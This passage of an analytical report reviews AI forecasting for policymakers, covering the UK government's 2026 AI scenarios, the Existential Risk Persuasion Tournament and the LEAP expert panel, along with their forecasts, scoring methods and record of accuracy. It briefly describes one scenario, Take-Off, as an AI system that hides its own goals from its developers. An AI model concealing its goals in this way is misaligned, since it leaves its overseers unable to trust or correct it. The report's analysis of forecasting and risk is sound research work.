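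The 2026 scenarios would suit this approach because they differ on things that people already measure. In early 2026, about one in four British firms used AI, and open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones, according to figures the office cites.

| Scenario | Firms that have adopted AI by 2030 | Gap between open-weight and closed models | UK unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
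| Slow Burn | A small proportion | Narrower | Little affected |
| Open Frontier | A sizeable minority | Much narrower | Little affected in most sectors |
| Augmented Growth | About half | Somewhat narrower | Stable |
| Transformation Economy | A majority | About 18 months | As high as in a recession |
| Take-Off | Most | Wider | Higher than in a recession |

The gap between open-weight and closed models is probably the most useful of the three indicators before 2030. A question might ask whether the best open-weight model will be more than nine months behind closed models at the end of 2027, using a named organisation's measure. A "yes" would favour the last two scenarios over the first three. Unemployment would also separate the scenarios, but in Transformation Economy it does not jump until 2029, so a question about 2027 would be of little use. A question about adoption would have to choose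 one definition, because Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe firms that have integrated AI into their business, whereas the other three scenarios and the official survey describe firms that have adopted or use it.

Pairing questions with scenarios has the same weakness as Rieber's clusters of questions about China, because nobody can score an official's view of how much a nine-month gap should raise the chance of the Transformation Economy scenario. Questions about the next two years may also miss a sudden breakthrough in 2029, when the most dramatic scenarios begin.

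Still, scenarios and forecasts are compatible, and the office gives no good reason to stop at scenarios. It is right not to assign a probability to Take-Off as a whole, but its argument does not apply to the individual developments within it. Some of these will clearly have happened or not before most of the plans that the scenarios are meant to test have taken effect. The government already has forecasters on Cosmic Bazaar who could estimate the probability of these developments, but there is no public sign that the office has asked them.

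### How departments have used them

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test their policies and that the scenarios are "in regular demand", but it does not list the departments or the policies. The trade press adds no independent evidence. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summarises the new report and its advice to officials but gives no example of either set of scenarios being used.

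Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the 2026 set. Officials from much of the government therefore know about the scenarios, but taking part in the workshops doesn't show that they have used them.

The best evidence of the scenarios' use is a case study by two officials from the Department of Health and Social Care, which the office included in its 2026 report. The department adapted the scenarios to test its strategies for health and social care. It used the names from the new set, so it must have been working with those scenarios before they were published. Its staff assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept four other uncertainties, including whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it from abroad. They then extended three of the scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off,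 further into the future.

For each scenario, the staff considered the effects on the health system, the care system, patients, the workforce and equality. They also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and what risks and opportunities they might bring. They coded the anonymised interview transcripts by theme and used the results to revise the scenarios.

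The department's choice of scenarios illustrates the problem with leaving out probabilities. By dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier, it gave no weight to a slowdown in AI progress. Its staff explained that the question for health and social care was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. Leaving out a slowdown may be sensible when looking for weaknesses in a plan, because more capable AI would probably put more strain on the system. But it is a poor way to decide how much to spend, since a hospital trust that buys expensive systems expecting an AI boom could lose a lot of money if progress slows. Even a rough probability of a slowdown would have let readers see the department's assumption and disagree with it.

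The case study supports placing the scenarios at the third level of uptake, because officials received them, adapted them and described the work in a government publication. However, the office that wrote the scenarios also issued the publication, and it had a reason to choose a success. The case study does not name a strategy the department changed, a budget it moved or a risk it had overlooked, so there is no evidence of the fourth level, an effect on a decision.

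## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its record on AI

The Government Office for Science gave no probability to Take-Off, its scenario of an AI system that hides its own goals from its developers. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked people for such probabilities a year before the office wrote its first scenarios. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. The institute wanted to know whether the two groups would come to agree if they argued for long enough, and whether people who make accurate forecasts over two years hold particular views about the rest of the century.

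### How the tournament worked

The institute looked for experts in university departments, company laboratories and organisations that study existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). It also advertised on blogs and Twitter, then chose the applicants with the most expertise. The largest group of specialists, 32 people, worked on AI, but they were not a random sample of AI researchers. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement regard AI as one of the greatest dangers of the century. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about the subject.

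*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper on whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, describes the tournament's main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The merged groups debated the questions again before each member submitted new individual forecasts. There were 59 questions. Many asked about several years, which is probably why the institute later counted 172.

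Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to such risks. The institute therefore rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon and gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

For forecasts about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organisers scored those predictions. Suppose a participant believes there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, but expects a median of 0.5% from the superforecasters and 3% from the experts. If the medians turn out to be 0.4% and 3%, she scores well, although her own forecast is higher than both. The theory is that someone who has thought hard about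 a question will also be good at predicting what other careful people conclude.

Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for knowing their colleagues, and superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. This may not be a reason to trust the lower numbers, because the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts.

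### What the two groups expected from AI

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000.

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
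| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Of all the threats, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

The AI specialists also expected AI to advance sooner than the superforecasters did. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports forecasts for an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The median date was 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI specialists. Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. The median probability was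 20.5% for the superforecasters and 46% for the specialists. Only nine specialists answered the first question and five the second, so a single specialist's change of mind could have moved either expert median noticeably.

The disagreement about extinction was only partly about when AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about how dangerous AGI would be.

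The exact figures deserve some caution because people are bad at estimating very small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed the wording and asked for odds. Nobody ran the same experiment on the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject for longer and were more used to probabilities. But their background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%, which may have influenced some of their answers. Hadshar also found that about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, which is nearly the same claim.

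### Why the debate changed few minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid people to share their best arguments. The superforecasters did move closer to one another. The spread of their estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI specialists, again about nine people, grew by 35%. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few participants to ask whether they had changed their minds. According to Astral Codex Ten, they mostly had not.

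Participants offered some mundane explanations. The superforecasters had been working for months by the time they met the experts, and many had lost energy. They also had to argue in written comments about dozens of questions at once. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that he would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human abilities. He wrote that many other superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament.

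The superforecasters did change their minds on a question about measurable AI progress. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, looked at forecasts of the best score that AI would reach by 2024 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%. In July 2022 a system called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%, and they raised their forecasts substantially in the later rounds. This proved correct, as the record reached 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt notes that some of the experts may have done better at the start only because they had heard about Minerva in time. The tournament spread news of a result more effectively than it resolved disagreement about what such results meant for humanity's future.

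### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises a study the institute published in September 2025. The study examined the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year, which covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

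Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules predict these well. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule, so an official offered a panel's forecast should ask what a simple extrapolation would have given.

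The similar overall scores conceal large differences on AI. The institute published the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
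| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. On the first three, they had to spread their probability over many possible scores, so 9.3% may be a less serious miss there than on a yes/no question.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them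 more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Some of their greater accuracy on AI may come from specialists' tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

### The Mathematical Olympiad question

The Olympiad question asked in which year an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that this was just enough for gold.

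If the question is treated as a yes/no question about a gold medal by July 2025, the Brier scores (lower is better) are as follows:

| Forecaster | Probability | Score if AI wins gold | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Someone who says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', but both groups scored much worse than an uninformed forecast of 50% would have. That same 50% forecast would have scored badly on most of the tournament's other unlikely events.

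Like any single question, this one is a poor test of which group was better. If the experts' 8.6% had been exactly right, their expected lead over the superforecasters would have been only 0.004, because AI would usually not have won, and both groups would then have scored close to zero. The result also depended on that year's problems. Epoch AI argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. If two problems had been as hard as the sixth, AI would probably have missed gold in 2025, and the superforecasters would have had the better score.

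The way the question entered the study adds another bias, because a question about when something will happen can resolve early only if it happens early. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would still be open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their caution. The benchmark questions are fairer because they concerned scores on a fixed date.

### Whom to ask about AI

An official choosing between the groups could compare the probabilities each had given the four AI results. The experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. The results were far from independent, since all four depended mainly on how fast language models improved. Counted as a single event, they favour relying on the experts by only two to four to one, whereas four independent results would have favoured it by about 65 to 1. This is a reason to give AI specialists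 more weight on near-term progress, but not to ignore everyone else.

Steinhardt compared forecasts of 2023 results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He ranked Metaculus first, about level with his own forecasts, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and forecasters on the platform Hypermind. He was assessing his own work on only two questions, and he judged the tournament's participants indirectly because they had forecast results for 2024, not 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws on the tournament in recommending frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The institute later set up a monthly expert panel to do something similar.

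How officials ask for forecasts may matter as much as whom they ask. A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that AI experts underestimated progress even more than general forecasters did, but he based this on informal conversations. The experts did better when they had to write down formal probabilities for a small reward. A department that consults a famous AI researcher informally is getting the kind of expert opinion that did badly.

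Not every forecast of AI progress is too slow, so it would also be a mistake to correct them all upwards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a later survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters had watched language models improve for two more years than the tournament's participants had, and were forecasting over a much shorter period.

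The 38 questions are almost no help in judging the forecasts of extinction risk. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about long-run risks. Few of the questions concerned AI, and none required forecasters to judge whether people could control a system more capable than themselves. If humanity is still here in 2100, the experts' 3% will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will score 0.00001, a difference too small to show which group forecast better.

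One argument for listening to the superforecasters on AI extinction, despite their record on benchmarks, is that the outcome would depend partly on how governments and armies responded, and AI specialists have no special knowledge of that. But other forecasters with good records were more worried. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 on a similar question, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 9%.

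An official may not need to choose between the two groups' forecasts. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when they had to divide $50 billion and assume that nobody was yet spending anything.

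The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the AI specialists put it at 9%.

### Government use

The organisers hoped that a shared set of probabilities would make it easier to see where people disagree in policy debates. But no government appears to have commissioned the tournament, and there is no public record of officials being briefed on its AI forecasts. Ezra Karger, who led the research, works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, part of the US central bank, though this does not show that the bank requested or used the forecasts.

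Researchers have used the results more than officials have. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe as the "gold standard", while acknowledging that they may be wrong. An official document may well quote the AI figures somewhere, since they attracted much attention in 2023, but no official is known to have said they affected a decision. The tournament has not clearly reached even the first level on the scale of uptake.

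## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute followed its 2022 tournament with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI roughly every month. The panel began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described the project and published its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* on 10 November. They had aimed to recruit the prominent experts policymakers would be most likely to consult.

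### Who is on the panel

LEAP has 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the number who answered the second one, in August and September 2025:

| Group | Members at launch | Answered the second survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 57 |
| Economists | 68 | 60 |
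| Policy and think tank staff | 119 | 97 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 |
| General public | About 1,400 | 1,022 |

Most of the economists and just over half of the computer scientists are professors. Only 20 of the 76 people from industry work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Most of the members of the public had actively participated in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

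Recruiting the people officials already listen to may make the panel less accurate, since earlier research found little relationship between eminence and accuracy. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, argues that government reports cannot easily cite forecasts from open platforms, because the experts policymakers rely on do not usually take part in them. He concedes that this may be unfortunate. Superforecasters answer the same LEAP questions, so comparing the two groups should eventually show how much accuracy, if any, the institute lost by choosing well-known experts.

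### How the institute asks and combines

Each survey, or "wave", has a theme. The first three covered general AI progress, AI in science, and the adoption and social effects of AI. Staff sometimes turn an open question into one they can score. For example, they asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations, then used the most common answers to write a forecasting question for the next wave. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and explained their forecasts in writing.

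When a question asks for a quantity, panelists estimate three numbers: a middle value that the result is equally likely to be above or below, a low value that it has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. LEAP's "median expert" forecast is the median of the experts' middle values, so the "median expert" may be a different person on each question.

The institute uses averages when panelists divide 100% among several possibilities, because medians may not add up to 100%. For example, if three people split their probability among three outcomes as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each outcome is 30%, for a total of only 90%, while the average for each is 33.3%.

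Every expert counts equally in these figures. The IARPA tournament showed that weighting forecasters by track record helps, but LEAP's experts had no scored record on AI questions when the panel began. Rosenberg says the institute is working to identify the most accurate AI forecasters on the panel.

The institute prefers questions it can score later, so that it can reward accuracy. Some of the most important questions about AI have no official statistic to settle them, so LEAP asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will say at a later date. The 2022 tournament used a similar method for its long-range questions.

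### What the panel expected for 2030

The first three waves produced these forecasts:

| Measure | Starting figure | Median expert's forecast for 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of US electricity used by AI | 1% | 7% |
| Share of US working hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| Self-driving cars' share of US ride-hailing trips | 0.27% | 20% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
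| Annual private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $260 billion |

The information in the survey probably influenced the forecast for working hours. Panelists saw a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues used the midpoint, 4.1%. The panelists' forecast of 18% therefore looked to them like a ninefold rise, but it is only 4.4 times the revised figure. Some of them might have given a higher forecast if they had seen the revised figure.

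The median of the experts' low values for working hours was 9%, so a typical expert saw a 75% chance of at least 9%. Experts disagreed more about science. A quarter of them predicted that half or more of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, and another quarter predicted 10% or less. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which people have solved only one. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and a quarter below 30%.

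This spread combines each expert's own uncertainty with disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 10% and another's on 20%, each with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 25 and the variance between their centres is also 25, so each source accounts for half of the total. The split in LEAP was almost the same, with 49% of the variation from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. A minister who consults only one expert therefore misses about half of the uncertainty, even if that expert acknowledges their own.

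Experts' forecasts differed little by profession. The institute compared the four groups of experts in pairs on every question where one answer clearly meant faster AI progress, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The institute described this as similar to chance, although chance alone would produce about 20. Because the comparisons overlap, it is hard to say whether the extra 12 reflect real differences. The results gave little support to the common belief that economists are more sceptical about AI than AI company staff are.

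Superforecasters agreed with the experts on most questions and usually expected less progress where they differed. They predicted that self-driving cars would provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts predicted 20%. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of comparable forecasts.

Forecasts from the leaders of the main AI companies were far outside this range. They had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past trends suggested. This contrast drew press coverage, including Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

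### The question about other panelists

One finding that contradicted the company leaders came from a question the institute had misreported. The survey described three versions of the world at the end of 2030. In the "slow" version, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" version, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The original white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid version and a 28% chance for the slow one.

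The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it does and 10% to choose it if it does not. On average, she expects 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of the panel to choose "rapid". Another expert is certain that progress will be moderate but thinks a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway. He should answer 25%, nearly the same as the first expert, although they have very different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress.

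The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored this question by squared error, which makes the average, 26%, the best answer for the first expert. If LEAP had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 10%, the more likely result. Few people are likely to work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster has said that he misread the question.

Yarrow Bouchard, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the problem in November 2025. A pseudonymous writer on the same forum, titotal, then worked through the mathematics and persuaded the institute that the wording was wrong. The institute corrected its online announcement on 25 November and the white paper by early December. The text now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to choose "rapid". Copies of the original white paper still circulate.

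The correction made the report accurate, but the survey still hadn't asked people for their own probabilities. Ezra Karger defended the design, saying that it separates a stubborn individual's views from the group's and gives the institute something to score. He also said that the mistake had little effect on the results, since several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. Both points are fair, and the question was one of 18, but it was one of the few that asked about AI progress in general. The survey could have avoided this problem by asking two questions, as titotal suggested, one for each person's own probability and one about the panel.

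Bouchard also complained that the slow version was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Connacher Murphy, the white paper's lead author, replied that some people thought the slow version had already arrived. The survey told panelists to pick the closest match, so someone who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow". But the 28% does not mean that progress would stop.

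### When the panel expects AGI

In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked them when this would happen, assuming that it would.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

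The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of this before 2100 at 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so they are not the years by which AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives a rough overall chance:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
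| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By this calculation, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The date is approximate because the calculation combines the medians of two separate answers.

The definition would exclude a system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but only the average translator. An official would therefore be wrong to read "2050" as the date when AI will transform office work. In the same wave, experts gave an average 70% chance that by 2040, a decade earlier, AI's impact would at least equal that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

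The institute had also asked that last question in the first wave, using a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver on which credit cards are level 7, electricity level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The comparison includes only those people, so the change did not come from members joining or leaving. Of the same group, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by that much.

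### Major risks and government restrictions

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered harm from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The experts gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035, which makes the overall chance by that year about 31%.

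For the worst outcomes the institute asked for conditional forecasts, one assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and the other assuming rapid progress. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Median expert's forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
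| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert was slightly less worried than the domain experts in the 2022 tournament, who gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 without that assumption. The 2022 group's links to effective altruism may explain some of the difference.

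The gap between the columns does not isolate the effect of faster AI, because a world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or more rivalry between countries, and forecasters would have taken that into account. The institute claims only that the comparison partially identifies the extra risk.

The question closest to the work of governments was when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. These forecasts imply that if there has been no restriction by 2028, there is a one in three chance of one in the following two years.

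On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the directive did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. This follows the question's wording, but many officials would call a government order that cuts off foreign users a restriction on an AI model. Anyone who quotes the 25% should explain that it excludes orders on models already released.

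Panelists who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also expected that the EU could use its powers under Article 93 of the AI Act from August 2026. Those who expected a later date thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it. Officials in the three governments may know more about this question than the panel, and some could affect the outcome.

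### How accurate the panel has been

Most of LEAP's forecasts concern 2030 or later. The early evidence of its accuracy comes mainly from tests of AI capability, on which the panel has been too cautious.

The panel's clearest underestimate of AI progress was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In the fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and noted that experts and superforecasters had made the same mistake in the 2022 tournament.

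A reader commented on the institute's post that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts were still wrong by a wide margin, but the evidence for this is a difference of about three problems.

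The forecast for FrontierMath looks worse. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the benchmark's first three tiers by 2030, which seemed cautious but plausible beside the 40.7% that Epoch AI reported for the end of 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By then Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. Even so, the median forecast was probably about four years too late, and the 23% of experts who expected a score of at least 90% by 2030 look right.

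Panelists in the eighth wave had more recent evidence and did better, at least for a few weeks. They forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. That horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. This exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

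The final figure will probably be well above all three medians, but it may be hard to establish. METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the early Mythos had already reached that level on the easier 50% measure. METR does not appear to have published a robust figure for any later model.

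The panel's longer forecast on the same benchmark is harder to defend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. The Government Office for Science gives two doubling rates for METR's 50% measure. At the slower one, a doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' date implies that each doubling would take about three years.

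In the fifth wave, respondents forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark comparing the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with that of forecasts a group of superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now probably level with the superforecasters. Parity does not settle when AI will beat them, but the superforecasters' date looks the best of the three and may still be too late.

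Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, disputes what it means. It complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of the fifth wave called superforecasters the most "bullish" group and left out their reservations. Many of them thought an AI win would come early for reasons unrelated to skill. The test contains many questions on weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from plentiful data, and the human scores come from different questions answered in 2024. One respondent pointed out that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually win by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one would be 64%. After the institute's announcement, Good Judgment repeated the objection about the old human scores in *Not So Fast*.

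The Millennium Prize question might also resolve early. The median expert thought the event it asks about was 60% likely by 2040. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) refers to a claim by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems. If the claim amounts to a solution and mathematicians accept it, the event will have happened 14 years before the deadline.

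The results so far don't show that the panel's forecasts are too slow on every subject, for two reasons. First, as with the 2022 tournament's Olympiad question, the earliest results favour people who expected fast progress. Second, nearly all the results are test scores. Nobody can yet check the forecasts about electricity, working hours or employment, and progress on tests may not quickly change how companies operate. Rosenberg has said that most forecasters, with some exceptions, substantially underestimate AI capabilities, but that the evidence on adoption and social effects is less clear. He has been disappointed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on capabilities, and he would like the institute to be able to name the experts people should trust.

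It cannot yet do so publicly. At the launch, the institute expected several questions to resolve by the end of 2025, but it does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel or for the groups within it. Until it does, an official could reasonably treat LEAP's median forecasts of AI capabilities as probably too low, and also look at the forecasts of the most optimistic quarter of experts. There is no similar basis for adjusting the median forecasts of AI adoption.

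### Who in government has used it

Open Philanthropy and a private donor, Craig Falls, funded the LEAP research, and no government commissioned it. The white paper includes a standard disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of Karger's employer, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

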